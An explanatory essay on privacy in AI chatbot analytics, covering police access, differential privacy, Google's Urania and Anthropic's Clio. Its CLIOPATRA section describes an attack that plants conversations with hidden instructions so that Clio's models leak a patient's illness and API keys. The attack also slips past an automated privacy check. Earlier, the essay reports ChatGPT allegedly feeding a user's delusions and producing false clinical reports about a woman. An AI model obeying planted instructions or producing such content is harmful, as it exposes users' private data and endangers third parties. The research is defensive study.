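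The European system doesn't settle the question of reverse searches either. OpenAI Ireland, like its American counterpart, requires requests to identify the accounts unambiguously. But the European rules start from a general right to data protection, so a user's case doesn't depend on whether typing something into a chatbot counts as giving up a claim to keep it private.

### When a provider should call the police

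So far, police have had to ask AI companies for information. The public-safety argument for companies sharing it without a request is that police sometimes won't know to ask, because only the company has seen the warning signs.

The dispute became urgent after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the attacker the previous year for violent content. Staff had considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police.

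In another case, the possible victim already knew she was in danger. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and produced false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers copies of his chats. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused for months to do what the judge did in less than one business day.

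Some companies report threats. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Kresak, 2026) describes an arrest in October after an AI firm told the police about a chat that threatened a shooting at the Lee County Sheriff's Office. If someone names a target and says they are about to attack it, few people would want the company to wait for a warrant. US law allows it to act without one, and OpenAI's policy permits disclosure to prevent death or serious injury.

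Most cases are less clear, and the numbers make a low threshold costly. Suppose that 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning serious violence. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 720 dangerous people and about 80,000 harmless ones, so

720 / (720 + 80,000) ≈ 0.9%

of its alerts would be correct. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but they would have to read the private conversations of 80,000 harmless people a week. Many of those people would be writing thrillers or venting about a boss. If reviewers wrongly passed on just 1% of them, the police would visit 800 innocent people every week.

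A visit from the police can make things worse for people who may harm themselves. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. That distinction is sensible, though it is hard to apply to someone who threatens both themselves and others.

A narrow duty to report seems justified when a human reviewer has read the conversation and found a specific, credible threat to someone other than the user. Tumbler Ridge is evidence that OpenAI's old threshold was too high in at least one case. We can't tell from that case how many harmless people a lower threshold would expose, because the people a company decides not to report don't appear in the news. Companies could publish how many users they refer to the police and how many of those referrals the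 police found worth pursuing. OpenAI publishes such figures for its child-safety reports, but its transparency page has none for threats of violence.

### The civil-liberties case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that chat logs deserve the same protection as letters and emails. It says people might stop asking how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or leave an abusive partner if they thought the government could read their questions. All three questions could interest someone with power over the asker, and a good answer could keep the asker safe.

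EFF wants AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish regular counts that list bulk orders separately. OpenAI already promises to notify users beforehand unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason, such as an emergency. That promise works less well for reverse searches, because people whose records the company checked and found irrelevant would probably never hear about the search. Nearly everyone affected would therefore have no chance to object.

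Police can fairly reply that a warrant requirement assumes they have a suspect, and that the Sherlock Holmes investigation began without a name. Banning every reverse search would have protected only a man accused of running child abuse sites, since his prompt was unique. A rule that allowed searches for one specific conversation but not for a topic would keep most of the benefit. Courts would still have to decide how specific a search must be.

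Warrant requirements do little to limit government requests for totals. Suppose a state government ordered a monthly count, by county, of people asking about abortion pills. It would learn nobody's name, so probably no individual could claim to have been searched. But it could send investigators to the clinics in the county with the highest count, just as the freight company in the earlier example could act against a whole team of dispatchers. Regulators have a reasonable claim to totals when they use them to judge the AI company, but a much weaker one when they use them to decide which members of the public to investigate. Little in the law described here prevents them from doing the latter.

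### Twenty million chats for a copyright lawsuit

The largest known disclosure of ChatGPT conversations came from a lawsuit, not from a request by police or regulators. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their work without permission, and they wanted the conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces that work.

In 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. EFF objected that this went far beyond the needs of the case and overrode the choices of hundreds of millions of people. The court later ended the requirement for new chats, but according to Suarez and Mieczkowski, the parties could still demand the chats OpenAI had already saved.

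The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million on January 5, 2026. The publishers had a reasonable argument, because nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles by looking only at the suspected copies.

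OpenAI had argued that this would invade its users' privacy. The argument may have been sincere, but it also helped OpenAI's defence. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. That is too simple, because a chatbot has to receive a message to answer it and many people want to keep their old chats, but a court can't order a company to hand over data it no longer has.

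Removing names from a full conversation protects people less than reporting it only as part of a cluster. If Dana's chat were in the sample, a reader might still learn that a cake decorator in a small town was eleven weeks pregnant and about to resign. The court limited who could see the logs and how they could use them, so the risk is much smaller than if OpenAI had published them. Still, the Stanford researchers in Anthropic's pilot saw no Claude conversations, while the publishers' lawyers got 20 million conversations from OpenAI because a judge found them relevant to a dispute that didn't involve the users.

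## The case for releasing nothing without a mathematical guarantee

The court that gave the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations set rules for their lawyers, and Anthropic sets rules for the staff who can trace a cluster to an account. Both arrangements work only if people follow the rules. Privacy researchers at Google favour a system in which it hardly matters who the viewer is. It releases only statistics that satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from them about a single conversation or person.

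Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) state this view most clearly in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. They would not let the company behind an AI tool see individual records or intermediate results such as labels, and would let it see totals only with a formal guarantee. They also assume that the company may try to look anyway, or tamper with the processing to learn about one person.

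Clio doesn't meet that standard. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *URANIA* that its privacy depends on how well a model follows instructions, such as leaving out proper nouns. A later model might follow them less well, and nobody can quantify the risk. Tamkin and colleagues' audit found no private data in Clio's clusters, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracted private information from a system of this kind.

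### What differential privacy limits

Imagine two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one includes Dana's and the other doesn't. Let M be a method of producing statistics that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Ignoring δ for now, this means that including Dana's conversation can make a result at most e^ε times as likely as leaving it out would. Because x and x′ can swap places, including it also can't make a result less likely by more than that factor. The factor is about 1.04 when ε is 0.04, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 1.2 million when ε is 14.

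Suppose Luis, the owner of the bakery, thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana's conversation is in the data. If ε is 1, the published statistics could justify raising his estimate to at most 23%. If ε is 0.04, the limit is 10.4%. If ε is 14, the limit is nearly 100%. These limits hold whatever else Luis knows, even if he has read every other conversation in the data.

The usual way to satisfy the formula is to add random noise to a count. Liu and colleagues use discrete Laplace noise, which takes the whole number z with probability

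Pr[z] = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) · e^(−ε|z|)

If ε is 1, the noise is 0 about 46% of the time, +1 or −1 about 17% each, and +2 or −2 about 6% each. Suppose the data contains 1,200 requests for resignation letters, including Dana's, and the published count is 1,201. The noise must have been +1, which has a 17% chance. Without Dana's request, the true count would have been 1,199 and the noise would have been +2, which has a 6.25% chance. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, the most the formula allows. The published count is within two of the truth about 93% of the time, so an analyst loses very little accuracy with a group this large, though the same noise would badly distort a count of five.

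Engineers can build larger systems from such counts because the privacy losses add up predictably. Two releases about the same conversations, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of at most 2. Counts of separate clusters have a combined ε no higher than that of a single count, because each conversation is in only one cluster. Nothing anyone does to a private result afterwards can make it less private, as long as they don't go back to the conversations.

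Most of these systems protect individual conversations rather than people. In the freight company example, if Sam had all 14 conversations about resigning or joining a union, noise sized for one conversation would barely change the count. Protecting Sam would take about 14 times as much noise. The count would then be off by 14 on average, making the report on his team useless.

### How Urania works

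Urania, developed at Google Research, produces named and described clusters of conversations, much as Clio does. But its mathematical guarantee covers the whole process and doesn't depend on a model leaving out private details.

The first step resembles Clio's. One model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and another turns the summary into an embedding. Liu and colleagues instruct the first model to list important names and organisations, so Dana's record might well mention Harbour Lane Bakery. The guarantee doesn't cover this record, which has to stay inside the system.

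Urania then groups the summaries with a version of k-means that adds noise, so that no single conversation can influence the cluster centres much. It assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never releases the assignments. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and drops any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

Urania then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. For Dana's, it might choose "resignation", "workplace", "email", "career" and "pregnancy". It can't choose "Harbour Lane" because that isn't on the list. The system counts how many of the sampled conversations received each keyword, adds noise to every count, and keeps only the keywords with the highest results. Since Dana can affect five counts, the noise has to be larger than in the earlier example,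 with ε/5 in place of ε. Her conversation adds only one to the count for "pregnancy", which is unlikely to rank above "resignation", a keyword that dozens of other people's conversations also received.

The list of keywords could itself reveal something if it came from private conversations. One of the ways Liu and colleagues built it was to have a model suggest keywords for each conversation, then keep only those that many conversations shared. Their method, private partition selection, adds noise to each keyword's count and keeps the keyword if the result is above

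τ = ⌈(1/ε′) · ln((e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) · δ′))⌉

where ε′ and δ′ are ε and δ divided by the number of keywords each conversation may contribute. With five keywords, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is 66. This is where δ matters. Publishing a word that only Dana used would prove that her conversation was in the data, and no finite ε allows that. With these settings, such a word has at most one chance in five million of getting through.

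Finally, a model writes each cluster's name and description from the surviving keywords alone. It may describe the cluster badly, but it can't leak Dana's conversation because it never receives the conversation or the summary. Hidden instructions in a chat don't help an attacker much either, because even if the model that chooses keywords follows them, they can affect only that conversation's five votes.

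In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) go slightly too far when they write that the summaries won't contain personal data even if the keywords do. This holds for a detail from one conversation, but differential privacy protects only the people who contribute conversations, not those they mention. If hundreds of people asked about the same manager by name, and the keyword list came from their conversations, his name could pass the threshold.

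### How much detail the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their own imitation of Clio, which they wrote because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. Both systems used Gemini 2.0 Flash to process LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers treated Simple-Clio's topics as correct and measured how many of them Urania found. They also had a language model read samples of conversations and choose the better of the two systems' summaries.

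The experiments varied the ε for clustering and for keyword counts, and used an ε of 1 each for cluster sizes and the keyword list. The totals below add all four values.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Share of Simple-Clio's topics found | Private summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |
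| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% | Not reported |

Liu and colleagues label the fourth row "high privacy", but an ε of 5 could still let Luis go from 10% to 94% in the worst case. Even that modest guarantee removed most of the detail, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the first row to about 300. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the clustering step. With more noise, this step produces fewer usable centres, and some centres lie so far from the real data that no conversation is assigned to them. Noise can also push an empty cluster over the size threshold, and Urania then gives it random keywords and describes a group that doesn't exist.

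The preference for private summaries, which reached 70% with a different keyword list, is hard to trust. When a language model scored the two systems' summaries separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, where a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which few people would choose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human judges might notice losses that the model missed.

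They also tested privacy with a membership-inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data. They wrote 99 ordinary conversations and one about a sensitive medical topic, then ran each system 200 times, including the medical conversation in half of the runs. The attacker looked for the published summary most similar to the medical conversation. AUC is the chance that the attacker ranks a run with that conversation above a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The attacker scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania.

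This is weak evidence for the "significantly stronger protection" that Knop and Liu claim. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone could easily move either score by 0.04. Simple-Clio's published instructions also leave out Clio's requests to omit private details, so the test doesn't show how Clio would have done. Urania ran with an ε of 21, which allows a factor of more than a billion. The better argument for Urania is its proof, which covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but the guarantee is useful only when ε is small.

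### Letting outsiders check the system

A proof about Urania doesn't help users if the company skips the noise or keeps a copy of the labels. One solution is to add noise on each person's device before anything reaches the company. But *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires far too much noise, while adding it centrally requires trust in the company. The paper proposes doing the work in a trusted execution environment, sealed hardware that encrypts its memory, keeps the operator out and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

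Google's "provably private insights" system combines this hardware with a language model and differential privacy. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises recordings. Google's developers wanted to know what people were recording, such as business meetings or reminders, but the transcripts are private.

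If a phone's owner has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process the transcript and the ε and δ they must use. Before uploading, the phone checks that a key service is running published code in sealed hardware, and that the code and the policy appear in a public log. The log prevents Google from using different policies for different phones. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs on the list.

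Inside the sealed hardware, a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a category. The software resets the model after every upload so nothing carries over to the next. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware. The key service also records which uploads the system has already used, because an analyst who could repeat the count many times could average the noise away. Wiping that record would destroy the keys as well.

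Anyone can build the published code and compare it with the log without Google's cooperation. This is a much stronger check than outsiders have on Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures. It shows how the system produced a figure, but not whether the model categorized the transcripts correctly.

The design also explains why these researchers don't rely on minimum group sizes. Suppose a company publishes any category with at least 50 uploads, and an employee wants to know whether Dana recorded herself talking about resigning. The employee runs the analysis on her upload and 49 fake ones about resigning. If the category appears, hers must be the fiftieth upload about resigning. Under differential privacy, her upload could change the probability of any result by at most the permitted factor, however many fakes the employee added.

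Outsiders still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Cheu and colleagues also warn that the system doesn't protect against side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes, which can reveal something about the contents. Lagzdin and Ramage report an ε of 1 for each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to each upload. The two descriptions agree only if each phone sends one upload per analysis, which the engineers have to arrange through the upload schedule.

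The approach suits Recorder because the transcripts start on people's phones, so Google never needs to hold a readable copy. A chatbot company usually stores conversations so that users can return to them. Analysing those records in sealed hardware would stop analysts from seeing the labels, but the company could still read the original conversations unless it sealed them too.

Google presented both systems to other engineers in June 2026. Tandon (2026), in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, called for a "provably private" standard for work on companies' servers. Pravilov (2026), in *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, covered the practical difficulties of running Urania.

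### Two million conversations about pictures

A November 2026 study of image generation in Gemini, Google's chatbot, is the best evidence that Urania can work at scale. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations that used Google's Nano Banana image models over 90 days in early 2026. People upload photographs of themselves and their families to these models, and Google restricts access to such images especially tightly. The researchers did not look at any images or read individual prompts, and Urania processed only the text.

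The study reports about 800 clusters:

| Category | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Social and viral images | 375 |
| Brands and marketing | 191 |
| Products and online shops | 135 |
| Architecture and spaces | 66 |
| Education and technical information | 64 |

Many of the clusters are far more specific than the Russian example suggests, including "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". Urania also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. In the social clusters, nearly 80% of conversations involved people, jokes and memes were rare, and users repeated a prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Much of the marketing work was for brands that Gemini didn't recognise, which may mean people were using it to start small businesses.

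Together, the published statistics have an ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of 0, a far stronger guarantee than in any of Liu and colleagues' tests. This guarantee covers one conversation, but someone with 50 conversations in the data would have a combined ε of at most 2. In the worst case, an observer who was 10% sure of something about that person could become 45% sure.

Random sampling probably explains how the total could be so small. If the system includes each conversation with probability q and then runs an analysis with privacy parameter ε, a standard result gives an overall value of

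ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

For example, an ε of 1 on a 2% sample becomes about 0.034, because Dana's conversation most likely wasn't in the sample. Without this effect, dividing 0.04 among 21 questions would add noise of several hundred to every count and swamp the smaller clusters, some of which had barely more than 50 conversations. The extra protection disappears if someone knows that Dana's conversation was in the sample. The study's section on privacy accounting gives neither the sampling rate nor the ε for each step, so readers can't check the total. They also have to trust that Google ran the analysis as described, because the study relies on differential privacy rather than sealed hardware.

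The study shows that Urania can produce specific, recognisable topics from millions of conversations under a strict guarantee. It is weaker evidence that the topics and percentages are right. Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't check the labels against the conversations, and they describe the results as directional. For the social category, they kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew about from the press, social media and blogs, so that part of the study couldn't reveal new trends. They also cite evaluators' preference for Urania's summaries but don't mention that the evaluators were language models.

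### Newer methods

The Gemini study cites two newer algorithms from October 2026. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) removes the clustering step that made Urania lose so much detail. A model writes a summary and five keywords for each conversation, and partition selection keeps only the keywords that many conversations share. The model proposes topics from those keywords, sorts the summaries into them, and repeats the process within each topic to find subtopics. Stronger privacy leaves fewer keywords, so the topics are broader. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the data and may not fit it.

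Cohen and colleagues tested Calliope on six public collections, including film reviews and questions to banks, with ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Calliope's descriptions made it easier to tell which documents belonged to a cluster, and it beat Urania in side-by-side comparisons, some of them by human raters. It did so even though Urania had twice the total ε. On the largest collection, Calliope cost about $175 to run and Urania about $40, a small difference for a company like Google. But none of the collections consisted of chatbot conversations, and Calliope still protects single documents rather than all of a person's documents together.

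*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions an analyst wants to answer. A model turns these into attributes, such as the user's task and the kind of reply, and builds categories for each, partly from the data and partly from general knowledge. SHIP then publishes a table of invented conversations in which combinations of categories occur about as often as in the real data. Anyone can query this table as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

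With an ε of 1, an AI agent correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat using SHIP's table, 45% using the next-best method and 6% using Urania's output. Urania was at a disadvantage because Google designed it for exploring topics, not for answering set questions. SHIP scored lower at an ε of 5 (53%) and 10 (59%), so the categories it happened to create may have mattered more than the noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reference answers used three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may have favoured it. SHIP also did badly at recovering the order of topics in long conversations.

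Other researchers now use Urania's approach as a baseline. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) compares its method with a Urania-style system that writes descriptions from public keywords and noisy cluster sizes.

### Private answers to bad questions

Differential privacy limits what a viewer can learn about Dana, but not their reasons for wanting the figures. Recorder's access policy doesn't include the question put to the model, so developers can change that question at any time. Lagzdin and Ramage present this as a strength, since the noise protects each user even from a question designed to single them out. But a developer could replace "Is this a business meeting?" with "Does the speaker sound ill?" and outsiders would see the same approved program running with the same ε.

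Large groups get little protection when the person asking the question is hostile. Suppose the state government in the earlier example found 400 conversations about abortion pills in one county. With an ε of 1, the published figure would fall between 397 and 403 about 97% of the time. The noise wouldn't deter investigators, and a woman there couldn't avoid them by keeping her own conversation out of the data, because the count would barely change.

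The same mathematical guarantee could apply to a study of suicidal users for a health ministry and a study of shoppers for an advertiser. Google's marketing staff helped write the Gemini study, and its findings on logos and product photographs are clearly useful to them. That may be a good use of the data, but an ε of 0.04 doesn't show whether it is.

If the rule applied to every viewer, it would also block some uses that most people would support. For example, Anthropic's safety staff couldn't have traced the search-engine spam network to the accounts behind it, because a system that hides whether any one conversation is in the data can't also identify who wrote it.

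## Whether protections without a mathematical guarantee hold

Differential privacy has drawbacks, so a company has good reason to do without it if ordinary safeguards already keep conversations private. Anthropic's Clio relies on several such safeguards, including leaving out names and running a final privacy check. Anthropic can safely publish the results if these safeguards can withstand someone trying to defeat them. But if they work only because few people see the results, they get weaker each time Anthropic shares the results more widely.

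Anthropic tells users that extensive testing confirmed that the Clio outputs it uses for research "contain no identifiable private information." Tamkin and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, warning that private details could get through if several safeguards failed together, though they thought this unlikely.

### Leaks without an attacker

Private text can reach a cluster's description without anyone trying to put it there. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens. Mehta generated 3,000 short artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted text.

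When the descriptions quoted example conversations, planted text appeared in 50 of those 52 clusters (96%). But only 51 of the 1,835 planted items appeared (about 3%), because each description quoted very few conversations. Someone browsing the clusters would find private details in almost every one, though any one person's details would probably stay hidden.

Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted any text that matched a known pattern, such as the format of an email address. No planted text got through, partly because the deletion software also had patterns for the planted text itself. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The software would have missed a description like "the pregnant cake decorator at the only bakery in town", a limitation Mehta acknowledges.

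Clio's descriptions don't quote conversations, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to them. The study is a good reason never to show viewers example quotations, but it doesn't establish what a determined attacker could do.

### An attacker who adds conversations

*CLIOPATRA*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, tests such an attacker. Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai of University College London, Emiliano De Cristofaro of the University of California, Riverside, and Peter Kairouz of Google Research attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's system, and ran it with four families of language models. They had Claude write 100 target chats about fictional patients, each giving the patient's age, sex, some symptoms and an illness from their medical history. They mixed these chats with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and ran the attack separately on each target.

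The attacker knows the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 illnesses the patient has had. The minimum cluster size is 50, so the attacker adds 49 conversations that resemble the patient's, hoping all 50 will form a cluster. Google's engineers guarded against the same trick in the earlier example of Dana's recording and 49 fakes. Here, the planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that lead Clio's models to mention the patient's illness in the cluster's description, which the attacker then reads.

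The attacker can also tell when the attack has worked. If the patient's chat ends up in a different cluster, the planted conversations usually fall short of 50 and Clio discards them. The planted conversations don't name an illness, so any illness in the description almost certainly came from the patient's chat. If the description doesn't name one, the attacker can decline to guess.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Patient's chat joined the planted ones | Attacker named an illness | Share of named illnesses that were correct |
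|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main result, recovering 65% of medical histories with nearly 100% precision, therefore comes from Qwen. The attack recovered only 17% with Claude, the model for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions. All 17 of those answers were correct, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true accuracy of about 80%. With Claude, an attacker who used a language model to interpret the descriptions and guessed whenever the attack failed was right 39% of the time, compared with 22% for guessing from age, sex and symptom alone.

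The attack depends on personal details surviving Clio's first step, in which Claude summarizes each chat. The summaries still included the illness in 49% of cases, the patient's sex in 53% and the age in 22%. Clio's instructions don't tell Claude to remove an illness, or a pregnancy like Dana's.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that revealing illnesses counts against Clio, even if Anthropic never promised to hide them, because Anthropic makes a much broader claim to preserve privacy. They also extracted API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to each other, from 56 of 100 programming chats. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary chats, because each target chat contained an instruction to reproduce the key exactly.

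### Large and small samples

The attack succeeds much less often on larger samples, where the patient's chat could fall into many more clusters. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the illness of 26% of patients when the sample had 1,000 conversations, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. The 2% represents only two patients, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%.

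Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations per study, drawn at random from far more. Suppose that a study includes one conversation in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would have to plant about 19,600. The target's own chat would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker can't improve those odds. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, the overall chance of success would be

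0.02 × 1/400 = 1 in 20,000

Planting extra conversations to allow for bad luck wouldn't help an attacker much. Clio bases each description on only 50 summaries from the cluster, so summaries of the extra conversations may take the place of the target's summary.

These odds are reassuring for a single study of all Claude users, but a report on one company's staff may draw on only a few hundred sessions. Annamalai and colleagues consider a system like Clio inherently unsafe with 1,000 or even 10,000 conversations. They didn't test workplace products such as Anthropic's smart reports. But an employer has a small sample, knows a lot about the people in it and can create accounts, so it could attack much more easily than a stranger reading a national study.

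### What the automated check missed

The attacker, knowing five symptoms, extracted an illness from 163 clusters across the four families of models. Clio's final privacy check rejected none of these clusters, even when a newer Claude model did the scoring. More than half got a perfect 5 out of 5, although their descriptions stated details such as the patient's age and sex.

The model's stated reason was that the descriptions contained no names and that the ages and illnesses were common. This is fairly reasonable by the standard it was applying. Thousands of 47-year-old men have trouble breathing, but the attacker already has one of them in mind. A check based only on the description can't account for what a particular reader knows. Anthropic's 2024 audit would have missed leaks like these for the same reason.

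Annamalai and colleagues also made a disguised version of the attack, which produced descriptions that looked like ordinary research topics. No more than 15% of them mentioned the patient's age, sex or symptoms. With Claude models, it worked on 25% of patients, compared with 26% for the original. The researchers believe it would fool human reviewers too, but they didn't test this. That is an important gap, because Anthropic's staff read every cluster before sharing the pilot data.

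Fixed categories should be harder to attack than free-text descriptions, because a hidden instruction can't make a model add an illness to a predefined label. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI sorts chats into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They argue that an attacker could still add fake users to a small group to reach that minimum, but they leave testing this to future work.

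Adding noise also helped. In an attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, only 48% of the illnesses extracted from the Claude version were correct. The noise sometimes put the wrong illness in a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the descriptions. An ε of 25 guarantees almost nothing in the worst case. At an ε of 50, the attacker was right 65% of the time with Claude and every time with Qwen.

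### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic arranged a different kind of test for its pilot data. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish, a document describing the risks, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any of the harms in the document, and according to Anthropic, it did neither.

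The lab linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the description repeated wording distinctive to that project. This didn't identify anyone, and Anthropic left the cluster in the release. But the link shows that distinctive text can pass through every safeguard, including human review, if enough conversations share it. Someone who plants conversations exploits the same weakness. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and try the lab's method on future releases itself.

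The lab's failure to identify anyone is good evidence because its members have broken other systems. The AI Security and Privacy Lab (2025) lists work showing that Diffix, a commercial system that added noise to database results, leaked private information through that noise. Its members also found errors in the privacy guarantees Google gave for data on 300 million Maps users. Annamalai had worked with members of the lab to attack Apple's privacy protections.

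Grouping conversations probably provides much of the protection, because a cluster describes what many people have in common. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) is instead about using AI agents to re-identify people in interviews that Anthropic had published as full transcripts, each of which contains many details about one person.

But the lab worked only from the finished clusters it received and couldn't plant conversations before Anthropic took its sample, so the audit doesn't contradict *CLIOPATRA*. *CLIOPATRA* didn't test its attack against Anthropic's full-scale sampling or its human reviewers.

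### What Anthropic counts as a privacy failure

The document that Anthropic gave the lab is a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and be able to do. Anthropic has since published an updated version, which lists four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude, such as a conversation about their bankruptcy
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a medical condition
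- learning something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation
- linking an organisation to something it hasn't made public, such as a planned product

An attacker can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Narrowing it to 20 real people would matter little if the cluster were about swimming, but much more if it were about ending a relationship. Anthropic doesn't count finding broad patterns, such as that some users are looking for jobs, or information that merely embarrasses the company as a successful attack.

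Anthropic imagines the attacker as a "motivated intruder", the term Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses for a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic also assumes that this person has the best available AI models and knows how Clio works.

Anthropic's intruder may be weaker than the British one in one respect. The law firm Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation* explains that the British test lets the intruder question people who know the target. Anthropic's examples of outside information are all public, such as news archives, social media and other published datasets. Luis knows things about Dana that no public source contains, and someone's boss or former partner is often more likely than a stranger to look for information about them. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* also advises organisations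 to consider rogue employees, but Anthropic's document doesn't cover the company's internal use of Clio.

### The European tests

Anthropic judges each release by three tests from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation closed on October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

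- No record isolation: the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

A conclusion is meaningful if it could affect a person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. Someone who knows that green is a popular colour might guess that Connor likes it, but the guess doesn't depend on anything Connor disclosed. One way to check whether a conclusion depends on a person's data is to produce the results with and without their records and see whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

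Data that passes all three tests counts as anonymous. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis, because the failure may not make anyone identifiable.

Under the draft, a method of identifying people can count as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, provided the attacker can tell whom it worked on. An attacker who guesses every employee's salary and gets one right, without knowing which, hasn't succeeded. An attacker can usually tell when the attack on Clio in *CLIOPATRA* has worked, so even a 2% success rate could matter. But the draft considers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use, so the difficulty of planting thousands of conversations matters too.

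Under the draft, the same data can also be anonymous for one viewer but not for another. A Stanford researcher might learn nothing about any individual from a cluster about leaving a freight company, but the dispatchers' manager could identify Sam from it.

### Recovering a missing count

Anthropic withholds counts that cover too few users, but a reader can sometimes work them out. In its own example, a cluster contains 100 conversations. Anthropic reports that 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, and withholds the figure for high frustration. The reader can subtract:

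100 − 70 − 29 = 1

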